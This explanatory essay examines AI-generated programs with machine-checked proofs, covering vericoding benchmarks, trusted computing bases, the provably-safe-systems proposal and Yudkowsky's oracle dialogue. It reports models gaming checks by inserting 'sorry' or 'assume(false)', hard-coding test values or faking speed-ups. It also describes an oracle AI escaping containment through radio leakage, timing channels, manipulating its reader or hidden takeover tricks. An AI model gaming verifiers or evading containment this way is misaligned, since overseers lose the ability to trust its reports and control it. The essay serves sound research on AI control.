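# AI-written programs with correctness proofs, and what changes when they are run

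## How a program is proved correct and then run

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. The proof covers every input within the specification, not only the inputs somebody has tested. Such proofs are long and tedious, so people leave the checking to a computer, and a proof is called machine-checked when a computer program has checked every step. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of formal verification back to Alan Turing but reports that only a tiny fraction of software is verified, because verifying a program takes much more human labour than writing one. Language models can now do part of that labour by writing a program and its proof together.

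The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk writes that a mathematician who formalises a result ends up with an archive of files that look like programs but, "unlike a computer program", have "no immediate further use". A program with a machine-checked correctness proof also starts out as text that a checker has accepted. But people write programs to run them, and a running program changes files, sends messages or drives machines. How much of the safety of an unused proof remains once the program runs?

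A novel answer is a result nobody foresaw, which has no effect until someone uses it. Suppose a traveller asks a colleague for the quickest walk to the station, and the colleague finds an alley on the map that nobody in the office knew about. The traveller can study the map, doubt it and take the usual road. A novel means is a method, unforeseen by the people responsible, of bringing about effects in the world. If the traveller instead asks a taxi driver to reach the station in ten minutes, the driver may do so by going the wrong way down a one-way street, and the traveller learns of this only when it is already happening.

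An AI system that returns only checked proofs can surprise people with novel answers. People disagree about whether an AI-written program with a proof can also surprise them by achieving its result in a novel way. Some hold that the proof makes the program safe to run. Others hold that a checked answer is safe only until it is executed, and a third group would ask for another proof about the program's effects.

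### A program that returns the larger of two numbers

Three tools recur in this field. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier and compilers that translate its code into C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python. Verus checks programs in Rust, a language common in low-level software, against specifications that developers write beside the code. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a system in which a person or a model builds a proof and the computer checks it.

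Take a function that receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. Its specification needs two conditions: the result equals a or b, and the result is at least as large as both. In Dafny the whole program looks like this, with each condition behind the word "ensures" and the executable part between the braces:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c == a || c == b
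  ensures c >= a && c >= b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The part between the braces is the implementation. An introductory post on the Verus blog uses the same function but begins with a faulty version in which the two branches are swapped, so it returns the smaller number. A test with the inputs 4 and 4 still passes. A test with 4 and 3 exposes the fault, but someone has to think of trying unequal numbers. For 64-bit integers there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs, too many to test them all.

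The proof is short and has two cases. If a is at least b, the code returns a, which is one of the two inputs, is at least a because it equals a, and is at least b by assumption. If a is less than b, the code returns b, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped. Every pair of whole numbers fits one of these cases, so the conditions hold for all inputs. The proof fails for the faulty version because when a is at least b, that code returns b, which may be less than a.

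Dafny and Verus can prove something this simple without help. They turn the code and the conditions into logical formulas and pass these to an automated prover called Z3. In effect, Z3 searches for values of a and b that would make the code break a condition, and verification succeeds if Z3 proves that none exist. The function does not run during verification.

The verifier cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of passes, so the author supplies invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every pass. For example, Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of a Dafny example program, finds the largest element of a list by walking through it and keeping the largest value found so far. One of its invariants is that this value is an element of the list. Invariants are part of the proof, and devising them is much of the work. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes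 writing such annotations as the main bottleneck in formal software development, and notes that even a simple method for evaluating a quadratic function may need more lines of annotation than of executable code.

A specification can also restrict the inputs. The Verus guide has a function that multiplies a number by eight using 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. Verus rejects the function until the programmer adds a precondition that the input is at least −16 and less than 16, because values outside that range would overflow. Verus then also rejects any call in verified code that passes 20 to the function.

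When Dafny checks a piece of code that calls another method, it uses only that method's specification, not the code inside. The Dafny tutorial states, "We don't care at all what happens inside each method when we call it". This keeps verification fast and lets programmers work on one method at a time. It also means that Dafny accepts any implementation that meets the conditions. The conditions for the larger of two numbers permit exactly one result for each pair, but they do not restrict how the program computes it, how long it takes or how much memory it uses. Weaker conditions can also permit more than one result. In the tutorial's example, a method meant to compute absolute values only has to return a number that is not negative, so a version that always returns zero passes.

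### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A fully detailed proof is a series of small steps, each of which applies one of a few logical rules to what came before. The author has to choose the right steps out of a vast number of possible ones, while the checker only compares each given step with the rules. In the example above, the one idea was to split the problem according to whether a is at least b, and a very simple program can make the handful of comparisons that remain.

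The de Bruijn criterion is a design rule for proof software. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the system stores the low-level proof in full so that an independent program can check it later. The proof may run to megabytes, but the checking program can stay small. In a proof assistant, the small part that accepts or rejects proofs is called the proof kernel. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the kernel is a few thousand lines long and that nothing else, including the AI, needs to be trusted. An earlier project, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, fitted the logic, the safety condition and the checker into fewer than 2,700 lines.

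People can read a program this small from end to end, and they can also write a second version of it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) is a second complete checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. It can recheck all of mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original. A false proof would then have to pass two checkers with different code, although an error in the underlying logic would affect both.

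A proof's validity does not depend on whether its author was careful, lucky or hostile. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had an operating system publish a safety policy and accept programs from strangers only if each came with a formal proof that it obeyed the policy. The system checked the proof and then ran the program. Someone who receives a program from an AI system and does not know how far to trust its author is in the same position, except that Necula and Lee required proof only of a safety policy, not of everything the program was supposed to do.

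Lean proofs usually contain tactics, small programs that construct the proof when the file is built. Tactics can do anything on the computer that other programs can, so building a proof file from an untrusted source means running that source's code. Partly for this reason, the Lean reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and it recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person first writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, and exports the finished proof. It replays the proof outside the sandbox using Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

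Even then, the person may have written the wrong theorem. The manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

### From source text to effect

Suppose someone builds the function above into a small command that reads two numbers from the keyboard and prints the larger. Getting from the proved text to the number on the screen takes several pieces of software and hardware, most of which do not appear in the proof.

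| Stage | What happens there | Does a typical proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The function returns a or b | Yes |
| Compiler | Translates the text into machine instructions | No |
| Runtime library | Manages memory, turns keystrokes into numbers and numbers into characters | No |
| Operating system | Loads the program and connects it to keyboard and screen | No |
| Processor and firmware | Carry out the instructions | No |
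| Inputs and outputs | Numbers come from a person or device and go to another | Only as values entering and leaving the function |

The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the running program. It grows considerably when the proved program is compiled and run. *Trust*, ammkrn's guide to what users of Lean rely on, separates trust in a proof about a program from trust in the compiled program. Someone who wants only the proof relies on Lean's logic, the checker and the machine the checker runs on. Someone who runs the compiled program also relies on the Lean compiler, which translates Lean into C, and on another compiler that turns the C into machine code. The list, which comes from a forum post by Carneiro, also includes the assumption that no "magnets on the hard drive or cosmic rays" interfere with the output.

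Lean lets a library author replace a definition with faster outside code when the program is compiled. The machine then runs the replacement, although the proof is about the original definition. The user has to trust that the two agree, an assumption that is easy to overlook.

In Verus, the boundary between verified and unverified code is also visible in the source text. Verus removes specifications and proofs before compilation, so they add no run-time overhead, but they also cannot stop anything while the program runs. Programmers can mark a function so that Verus uses its stated conditions and ignores its body. The Verus guide does this with a function that prints a number, and notes that projects commonly leave input and output unverified. Verus checks that verified code respects a function's precondition, but unverified code can still break it. If unverified code does this by passing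 20 to a function proved to multiply by eight, the proof does not apply to that call.

Dafny and Verus have a larger trusted computing base than Lean even before a program is compiled, because their users rely on Z3 and on the translation of the program into formulas, neither of which is small. In a talk, Lean's developers called Dafny's trusted computing base "vast". They have a competing product to promote, but Lean does have a small kernel that checks proofs, whereas Dafny and Verus have no such kernel to catch the error if a fault in Z3 lets a false claim pass.

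Engineers can change which parts of a system are proved and which must be trusted. SampCert, which adds calibrated random noise to statistics to protect the people in the data, has proofs in Lean and runs in an Amazon cloud service. A purpose-built code extractor prepares it to run, so users must trust the extractor instead of the Lean compiler, according to the same talk. Necula and Lee attached their proofs to native machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Other projects trust different parts and publish which ones. For example, *seL4*, the paper on the verified operating-system kernel of that name, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct.

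*Dafny Basics*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, says that once a program is verified "no further testing is necessary". That is close to true of the source code, measured against its own specification, but not of the installed command, because a test also exercises the compiler, the library and the machine, which the proof does not. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* runs its verified programs against outside test cases as an additional check, which is more cautious.

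Running the program can have effects beyond printing a number. If the command sets a thermostat, the larger number becomes a temperature. The theorem only relates the two input integers to the output, so it doesn't establish whether that temperature suits the room, which depends on the wiring, the heater and the people inside.

### How a language model writes a program with its proof

Bursuc and colleagues introduced the term "vericoding" for having a language model write a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which a model writes code from a loose description in ordinary language, with no proof.

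The specification comes first, and in the simplest arrangement a person writes it. It need not be elegant. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that the two always agree. Bursuc and colleagues drew their 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, software library documentation and existing collections of verified programs. Language models converted many of these into formal conditions or translated them from one verification language to another, so a large part of the set was not strictly human-written. When the researchers read a small sample of successful results by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

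The model receives a file containing the specification, any definitions it depends on, and gaps for the program and proof. It fills the gaps with an implementation, a proof and any auxiliary functions and lemmas it needs. Between attempts, it may revise the program as well as the proof, sometimes because a different program is easier to prove correct. The final code therefore depends partly on what the verifier could handle, and the person who wrote the specification may never have imagined an implementation of that kind.

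Two checks follow. First, a script looks for code that would bypass the verifier. In Lean, a model can write "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. In Dafny or Verus, it can write "assume(false)", which tells the verifier to accept a false statement as true. Anything can be proved from a false statement, and the Verus guide uses this one to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A model could also rewrite the specification so that any program would satisfy it, so the researchers prevent models from changing the specification. They also prepared for a model that would open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, which would make the verifier skip the specification, but no model tried this.

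The completed file then goes to Dafny, Verus or Lean. If both checks pass, the task counts as solved. If not, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in total in most of the experiments. Success rates for the 2025 models ranged from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, and the solutions were typically under 100 lines long. A solved task is source code with a valid proof (the top row of the table above), but someone still has to compile it, connect it to something and run it.

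Some researchers now use "vericoding" more broadly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes it as the task of making code, specification and proof consistent with one another, and *AlgoVeri* (2026) also lists all three among the things a model must produce. When the model writes the specification too, the checker compares the model's program with the model's own description of what it should do. The proof can be valid, but until a person has read the specification, there is no reason to think it describes what anyone wanted.

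## The case that a proof makes an AI-written program safe to run

People who hold that a proof makes an AI-written program safe to run begin by keeping the specification out of the AI system's hands. People decide what the program has to do, write it down in a formal language and freeze it. After that, they argue, it no longer matters who or what writes the program. Their argument has four steps:

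1. People write the specification.
2. An AI system that nobody has to trust supplies a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small checker, which the AI system did not write and cannot alter, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If the checker accepts the proof, the program meets the specification on every permitted input, whatever the AI system was trying to do.

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in symbols. A specification is a pair (P, Q), where P is a condition on the input and Q relates the input to the output. The model must supply a program π and a certificate κ, which is either the proof or the material from which a verifier can construct one. The verifier must be able to establish that, for every input x satisfying P, π terminates on x and returns an output y such that Q(x, y) holds. For the function that returns the larger of two numbers,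 P allows every pair of whole numbers and Q consists of the two "ensures" conditions.

That statement applies no matter who wrote the program. A hostile AI system can submit a false proof, but the checker will reject it. It can also look for a harmful program that satisfies Q and submit a valid proof. In the example of the larger of two numbers, it could not find a program with a harmful output, because Q permits exactly one output for each input. Where Q permits several outputs, the system chooses among them, but the people who wrote Q have already accepted all of them. Proponents can therefore answer the worry about novel means by saying that a program may work in a way nobody foresaw, but its results stay within limits that people agreed to beforehand.

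### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling advanced AI on this argument. They consider training AI systems to share human preferences useful but inadequate, because anyone can obtain an open model and alter it for malicious ends. They want protection that holds even against a very capable system trying to defeat it. They choose mathematical proof because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement if the logic is sound. In discussion of the proposal, its defenders concluded that people can use untrusted AI systems for design and software work, as long as they demand a formal proof with each result.

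The plan divides the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a program needs, writing the specification, writing the code and writing the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with AI helping them notice requirements they have left out. AI systems may do the other three tasks but may not write the program that checks the proof. They cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath as an example of how small a checker can be. It runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

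Tegmark and Omohundro expect that people will mostly run ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. An AI system would write down what it has learned as code, or a second system would extract it from the first one's network. They concede that an AI system may need human-level intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers would consider that too late. Vericoding does not attempt the extraction, so its successes support only the part of the plan about writing code and proofs.

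"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" defends the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. The paper argues that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find that way. This is correct in principle for a precisely described finite machine, since one could list and examine every state. But the list for a real computer would be far too long to write down, so a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a flaw exists. The theorem also applies only to the description of the machine, which may leave out something about the machine itself.

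### Why a proof is harder to cheat than a test suite

De Moura reached a similar position in a February 2026 essay, starting from the amount of code AI systems now write. One of his examples is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can build a bootable Linux, but according to de Moura it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. He argues that an author who works hard enough can pass any fixed set of tests without solving the general problem. He writes that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs.

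De Moura extends the argument to sabotage. Someone who corrupts a model's training data, or takes over the service people use to access it, could plant subtle flaws in everything the model writes and study the tests to evade them. A formal specification defines correctness independently of the model. For the same reason, he does not want one company to supply both the AI and the verifier.

Other researchers have documented this kind of cheating in programs that AI systems wrote for speed. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that appeared to run six times as fast because it regenerated the test values instead of storing them. It also cites an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs that an automated optimisation system had accepted. A proof that the fast program always agrees with the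 original would have ruled out these failures.

A program can still satisfy a weak specification without being safe, as de Moura's example of a security flaw helps to show. An AI system rewrites an encryption library, and a branch in the new code depends on the bits of the secret key. The program's running time then reveals something about the key. This is a side channel, a route by which a running program gives out information outside its official outputs. De Moura says that a formal proof of constant-time behaviour would catch the flaw at once, and it would, because the specification in his example requires constant-time execution. If the specification required only the correct encrypted output, the flawed library could have a valid proof.

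Writing a good specification is therefore most of the remaining work. De Moura's shortcut is to use a slow program as the specification of a fast one, and Ye, Ghai and colleagues have tried this on a large scale. They gave AI agents an existing function f and asked for a faster function f′, with a proof in Lean that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. One of the functions takes a list of numbers and finds the length of the longest rising sequence that can be left by deleting some of them. For 5, 2, 7, 3, 8 the answer is 3, for example with 2, 7, 8. The original tries both keeping and dropping each number, so the number of steps can double with every number added to the list. The agent's version stores in a table the best length found from each position and looks it up instead of recomputing it. This is a different algorithm, but the proof guarantees that it gives the same answer as the original for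 every list.

The agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 out of 189 such functions. Most gains were modest, with a median speed-up of about 12%. In a second experiment, the researchers used AI to translate 17 real applications into Lean. Agents then made 92 proved replacements inside them, which sped up 47 of 51 typical uses.

Requiring a new program to match an existing one is a strong specification because it fully determines the result, but it also preserves every mistake in the original. In the experiment with real applications, the proofs compare the new Lean code with the older Lean code. The researchers relied on testing to compare the older Lean code with the original C, C++, Go or Rust.

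### How often AI systems succeed

For decades, the argument about untrusted authors applied to few programs because people had to write the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro call the work that went into the verified operating-system kernel seL4 "gargantuan", and their plan depends on AI systems doing such work quickly and in large amounts. The vericoding benchmark was the first large measurement of whether they can. It has 3,029 specifications in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean, and Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on those that passed their quality checks. They reported a 44% success rate in Verus, in addition to the 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean already mentioned.

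In those percentages, a task counts as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. Individually, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, solving 67.5% of tasks, and GPT-5 did best in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%). The Lean figures exclude 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers report separately.

The tasks may not have been equally hard in each language, so these rates don't show that Dafny is three times as easy as Lean. Some tasks were poorly translated from one language to another. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but executable Verus code uses machine integers, so a Verus proof often has to rule out overflow as well. About a quarter of the Lean tasks relied on a feature so new that the models had probably seen few examples of it, and all nine models together solved only 7.6% of those tasks.

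*AlgoVeri* removes much of this problem. Experts in formal methods wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, including algorithms for sorting, balanced search trees and maximum flow through a network. These are harder than most tasks in the earlier benchmark because correctness depends on properties of a whole data structure. A model had to produce a program and proof that the verifier accepted, and a second language model then judged whether the program used the requested algorithm.

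| Language | Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | *AlgoVeri*, Gemini-3 Flash | *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

Dafny stays ahead even with identical specifications, so its lead is not merely a product of easier tasks. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain, since GPT-5.3 Codex solved equally many tasks in both. (It also had only eight rounds of repair, against fifteen for Gemini-3 Flash.)

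The Dafny verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions, but only 40.3% of all its solutions also passed the second model's check. Some of the rejected solutions bypassed the verifier, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others had valid proofs but used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. One of these, a structure for tracking which items belong to the same group, omitted the step that keeps later lookups fast. That program would suit someone who only cares about the result, but its specification did not express everything the task asked for.

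Results improved quickly during 2026. Li and colleagues observed that models usually write a program first and then struggle to prove it correct. The choice of program can make the proof harder than necessary. For example, a program that finds the largest element of a list by comparing the first element with the largest of the rest has a proof with the same structure. If the program instead keeps a running maximum as it goes through the list, the proof needs an additional invariant that isn't in the specification. Li and colleagues therefore had models plan the program and proof together. On *AlgoVeri*'s Lean tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.1% with this method and 39.0% without it.

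Verina is a set of 189 Lean tasks, from which Ye, Ghai and colleagues also took their functions. GPT-5.5 scored 77.2% on it with joint planning and 72.0% without. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that OpenAI's o3 had earlier scored 4.9%. Part of the rise comes from more generous conditions, since Li and colleagues allowed up to $30 and three hours per task, but that can hardly explain all of it.

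Larger programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects, each with several modules and a set of specifications that the program had to meet together. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. The lower completion rate matters because a program with even one unproved specification can still contain the bug that specification was meant to exclude. On 108 tasks that Li and colleagues derived from real software libraries, the best success rate was 22.2%.

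Models do even worse when they also have to write the specification. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Verus. The strongest model wrote correct ordinary code from a description in 97.51% of cases, but produced a correct specification, program and proof together in only 6.76%. When it only had to write the proof, it succeeded in 13.82%. This result counts more against the argument for untrusted authors than the 6.76% does, because that argument leaves the specification to people.

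Proponents can also point out that a low success rate wastes money and time but does not make the accepted programs less safe. When a model fails, the checker rejects its work and nobody runs the program. Long proofs don't burden users either, because no person has to read them. In Ye, Lou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of program per project and over 1,000 lines of proof. De Moura reports that a general-purpose model has already proved, with little human guidance, that a Lean version of the compression library zlib restores the original data.

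The checker in these experiments is less simple than the argument suggests, because Ye, Lou and colleagues used more than Lean's kernel. Their grading program copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, so the agent cannot change the specifications, and rejects proofs that depend on axioms the agent has added. A set of rules and a language model then check for other tricks, including definitions whose executable behaviour differs from the behaviour the proof describes. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete, 14% failed because the grader rejected the work for cheating. The kernel can certify a theorem from an untrusted author, but anyone who wants to run the author's program also needs these other safeguards, and the language model among them offers no mathematical guarantee.

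### What the argument needs in order to go through

A checked proof shows that the program's output satisfies Q whenever its input satisfies P. A proponent needs further premises to conclude that the program is safe to run.

People must have chosen P and Q so well that they would accept any program that satisfies them, even if its author searched for the worst one. Tegmark and Omohundro think that some important specifications are easy to write, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But that specification would allow access to a thief with a stolen password. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a medical device or a voting system expresses values as well as logic, and that someone must decide what "correct" means. Even simple specifications contain errors. *AlgoVeri* cites a report by the company Harmonic of faults in 10% of the Verina tasks. *Verified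 but Vacuous* (2026) asks what "verified" should mean for model-written code, when evaluations typically report only how often a verifier accepted it.

The machine must also run the program that the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want not only a proof checker but also processors and operating systems that refuse to run any program without a suitable proof. They also want proofs about that hardware, including proofs that it resists tampering. They list a framework for such hardware among the unsolved research problems, so for now users depend on the trusted computing base of an ordinary computer.

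Finally, the specification has to limit the effects that matter. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an advanced AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Their plan therefore uses secure hardware to check each proposed action of a drone or a DNA synthesiser against formal rules, which requires precise models of physical and social systems. The vericoding experiments mostly concern functions that take a value and return one, and include no comparable checks. Ye, Ghai and colleagues exclude input, output and calls to outside code from their proofs, because Lean does not define what those operations do. This hardly matters for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, since that is all it is supposed to do. But a program that sends payments or operates a valve needs a specification that covers those actions, because a proof about its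 return value does not limit them.

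## The case that the safety of a checked answer ends when it is run

Some people accept everything a proof checker certifies but would still not run a program on that basis. They think a proof that is only checked is safe mainly because nobody acts on it. Running a program written by an AI system has effects, and a theorem about the program's text may cover few of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has explored how much people would have to give up to make an AI system's answers safe. Critics of program verification made a related argument decades earlier, with human programmers in mind.

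### What it takes to make an oracle safe

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a genie is one that carries out tasks in the world. Yudkowsky compares them in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob.

Alice wants to build an oracle because it sounds safer than a genie. Bob replies that its safety is limited by how well its builders can give it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else. He also argues that an oracle would have to be much safer or much easier to build than a genie to make up for its lack of power, since a genie could protect people from other dangerous AI systems. An oracle that writes the code for a genie would be just as useful as a genie, in his view, but no easier to build safely.

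Alice then adds one restriction after another, and Bob looks for a way around each:

1. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on the flow of electrons in the transistors, which the AI might learn to control.
2. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob says that it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers.
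3. She tells it nothing about humans. Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code.
4. She limits each answer to a few bits. Bob raises the problem of timing, since the moment at which an answer arrives can also carry information.
5. She controls the timing. Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits.
6. She suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that the AI could choose its answer to steer the future towards another hostile AI.

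Nobody can check the answer to that last question, so even one bit is too much. In Alice's final design, people choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard set of axioms for mathematics. The AI produces a proof, which goes to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel. Bob agrees that this "complete system might actually work".

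The design differs from the question about policies because the AI cannot produce a 1 unless the theorem has a proof. It can withhold a proof, so a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived. But the AI cannot use the verdict to persuade anyone of something false.

Bob next complains that the system is "now useless". Alice could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, has a proof, but he doesn't see how the answer would save the world. She replies that the box could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob says it would have put MIRI's own research only a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up theorems. His complaint is weaker for software, where people often know which theorem they want, as when they ask for a faster version of an existing program.

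Finally, Alice proposes that the system suggest theorems too. It might outline a design for an AI that can build successors, and prove something about the design. Bob worries that the outline could contain a hidden trick that lets the system take over later. Being allowed to choose the theorem gives the system "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence the AI systems that people build next.

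### From a one-bit verdict to a program

Yudkowsky does not discuss verified programs in the dialogue, so applying his argument to them is an inference. If people write a specification and an AI system delivers a program with a proof that the program meets it, those people keep some of Alice's safeguards and lose others.

| Alice's final design | A delivered program with a proof |
|---|---|
| People state the whole theorem in advance | People state the specification, but the AI writes the program that the theorem is about |
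| A verifier checks the proof | A verifier checks the proof |
| People receive one bit | People receive the full text of the program |
| Alice controls the timing of the answer | Running time may vary with the data unless the specification forbids it |
| Thermite destroys the verifier after one answer | People keep the program, copy it and run it many times |
| The computer has no robots and only a radio link | The program has whatever access its users give it |

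Only the proof check stays the same. The change to the theorem is easy to overlook. "The Riemann hypothesis has a proof" is a complete statement before the AI starts work, but "This program meets the specification" is incomplete until the AI writes the program. The AI therefore supplies part of the theorem as well as its proof. It has less freedom than in Alice's last proposal, since people still write the specification, but more than in the design that Bob accepted. How much more depends on how many different outputs the specification permits.

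Returning to one-bit answers would not solve this. An unsigned comment below the dialogue describes how to extract a long solution by asking whether some valid solution starts with 1, or with 0. To get a program this way, someone would ask for a proof that some correct program begins with 1, ask about 0 if no proof arrived, keep whichever digit was proved, and repeat for the next digit. Every verdict would be reliable. But wherever both digits could lead to a correct program, the AI could choose between them by withholding one of the proofs. The comment acknowledges that a system that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble. The person would end up with a correct program of the AI's choosing, much as if the AI had supplied it all at once.

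In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) describe an oracle as a system that influences the world only through its user. They do not consider flaws in a mathematical oracle inherently risky while people use it only for mathematics. But the same flaws may become dangerous inside a larger AI system, which could exploit them to give its user answers that are hard to verify.

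*Program and Code* makes a similar distinction between mathematical models and programs. A mathematical model needs something else, such as the bridge or car it describes, to have a physical effect, but a program does not. Somebody still has to decide to start the program, but it may then act thousands of times without anyone considering each output the way a reader could consider each proof.

### The claim about checkable outputs in *AGI Ruin*

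Yudkowsky makes a more general claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 30, he claims that no "pivotal" output exists that people could check and that would "safely save the world but only after checking it".

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. His example of how much power this would take is burning all GPUs, the processors that AI systems run on, although he says he does not advocate it. A verified compression library can be very useful without being pivotal, so point 30 does not show that running one is dangerous. Yudkowsky also says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle, but he thinks people are not on course to solve these problems in time, on the first attempt that matters.

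His argument for point 30 starts from the premise that if people cannot already perform a pivotal act, the AI has to discover something they don't know, at the very least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People therefore cannot work out all the results of that sequence themselves. If they could, he argues, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that field. Similarly, he writes elsewhere in the list, someone from the thirteenth century could study an air conditioner's design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits laws of physics they do not know.

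In a proposal published a year later, Tegmark and Omohundro take the opposite view about software that comes with a formal proof. A small program can check a proof that no person could follow, which is a good answer to the demand that an output be *humanly* checkable.

Yudkowsky is concerned with all the results of an action, but a proof covers only those that somebody put into the specification. A person from the thirteenth century could confirm that every pipe in an air conditioner had the length shown in the drawing and still not expect cold air. For a pivotal act, people would have to specify in advance everything it must not cause, which is far harder than specifying the output of a compression library.

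### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) criticized program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* without a superintelligent author in mind. They asked why anyone should believe a proof about a program. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss its proof, rework it and use it elsewhere, and that formal logic plays little part. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group's proof supported the American result.

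De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would discuss a program's proof in this way, because the proof would be long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". But they expected the message for a real program always to be "NOT VERIFIED" because, they wrote, any complex human artifact is imperfect.

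That prediction was wrong, since AI agents now write long proofs. People still carry out the social process that De Millo and colleagues considered essential, but they apply it to the proof kernel instead of to each proof. A specification needs the same attention but often has far fewer readers.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he says the paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. His main objection is that it compared sensible engineering without verification to a view held only by the most naive supporters of verification, though he concedes that there were "quite a few" of them.

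Even if someone has good reason to believe a proof, two things can go wrong when the program runs. The machine may not behave as the proof assumes, or it may do exactly what the theorem describes and still have effects nobody foresaw. Critics of verification often make these points together, but each rests on a different argument.

### Whether a proof can guarantee what a machine does

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof can guarantee a machine's behaviour. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he called causal models of those structures. People can prove things about an algorithm by logic alone. A program in his sense makes a physical machine do things, and he held that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing its performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". For the function that returns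 the larger of two numbers, logic shows which result follows from the rules of the programming language, but only experience can show that a particular chip obeys those rules.

Ten researchers, including the software-safety specialist Nancy Leveson, attacked the article in a March 1989 letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused Fetzer of inventing a straw man, since he cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee of how a program would execute on hardware. They also said he seemed unaware of work applying formal verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware.

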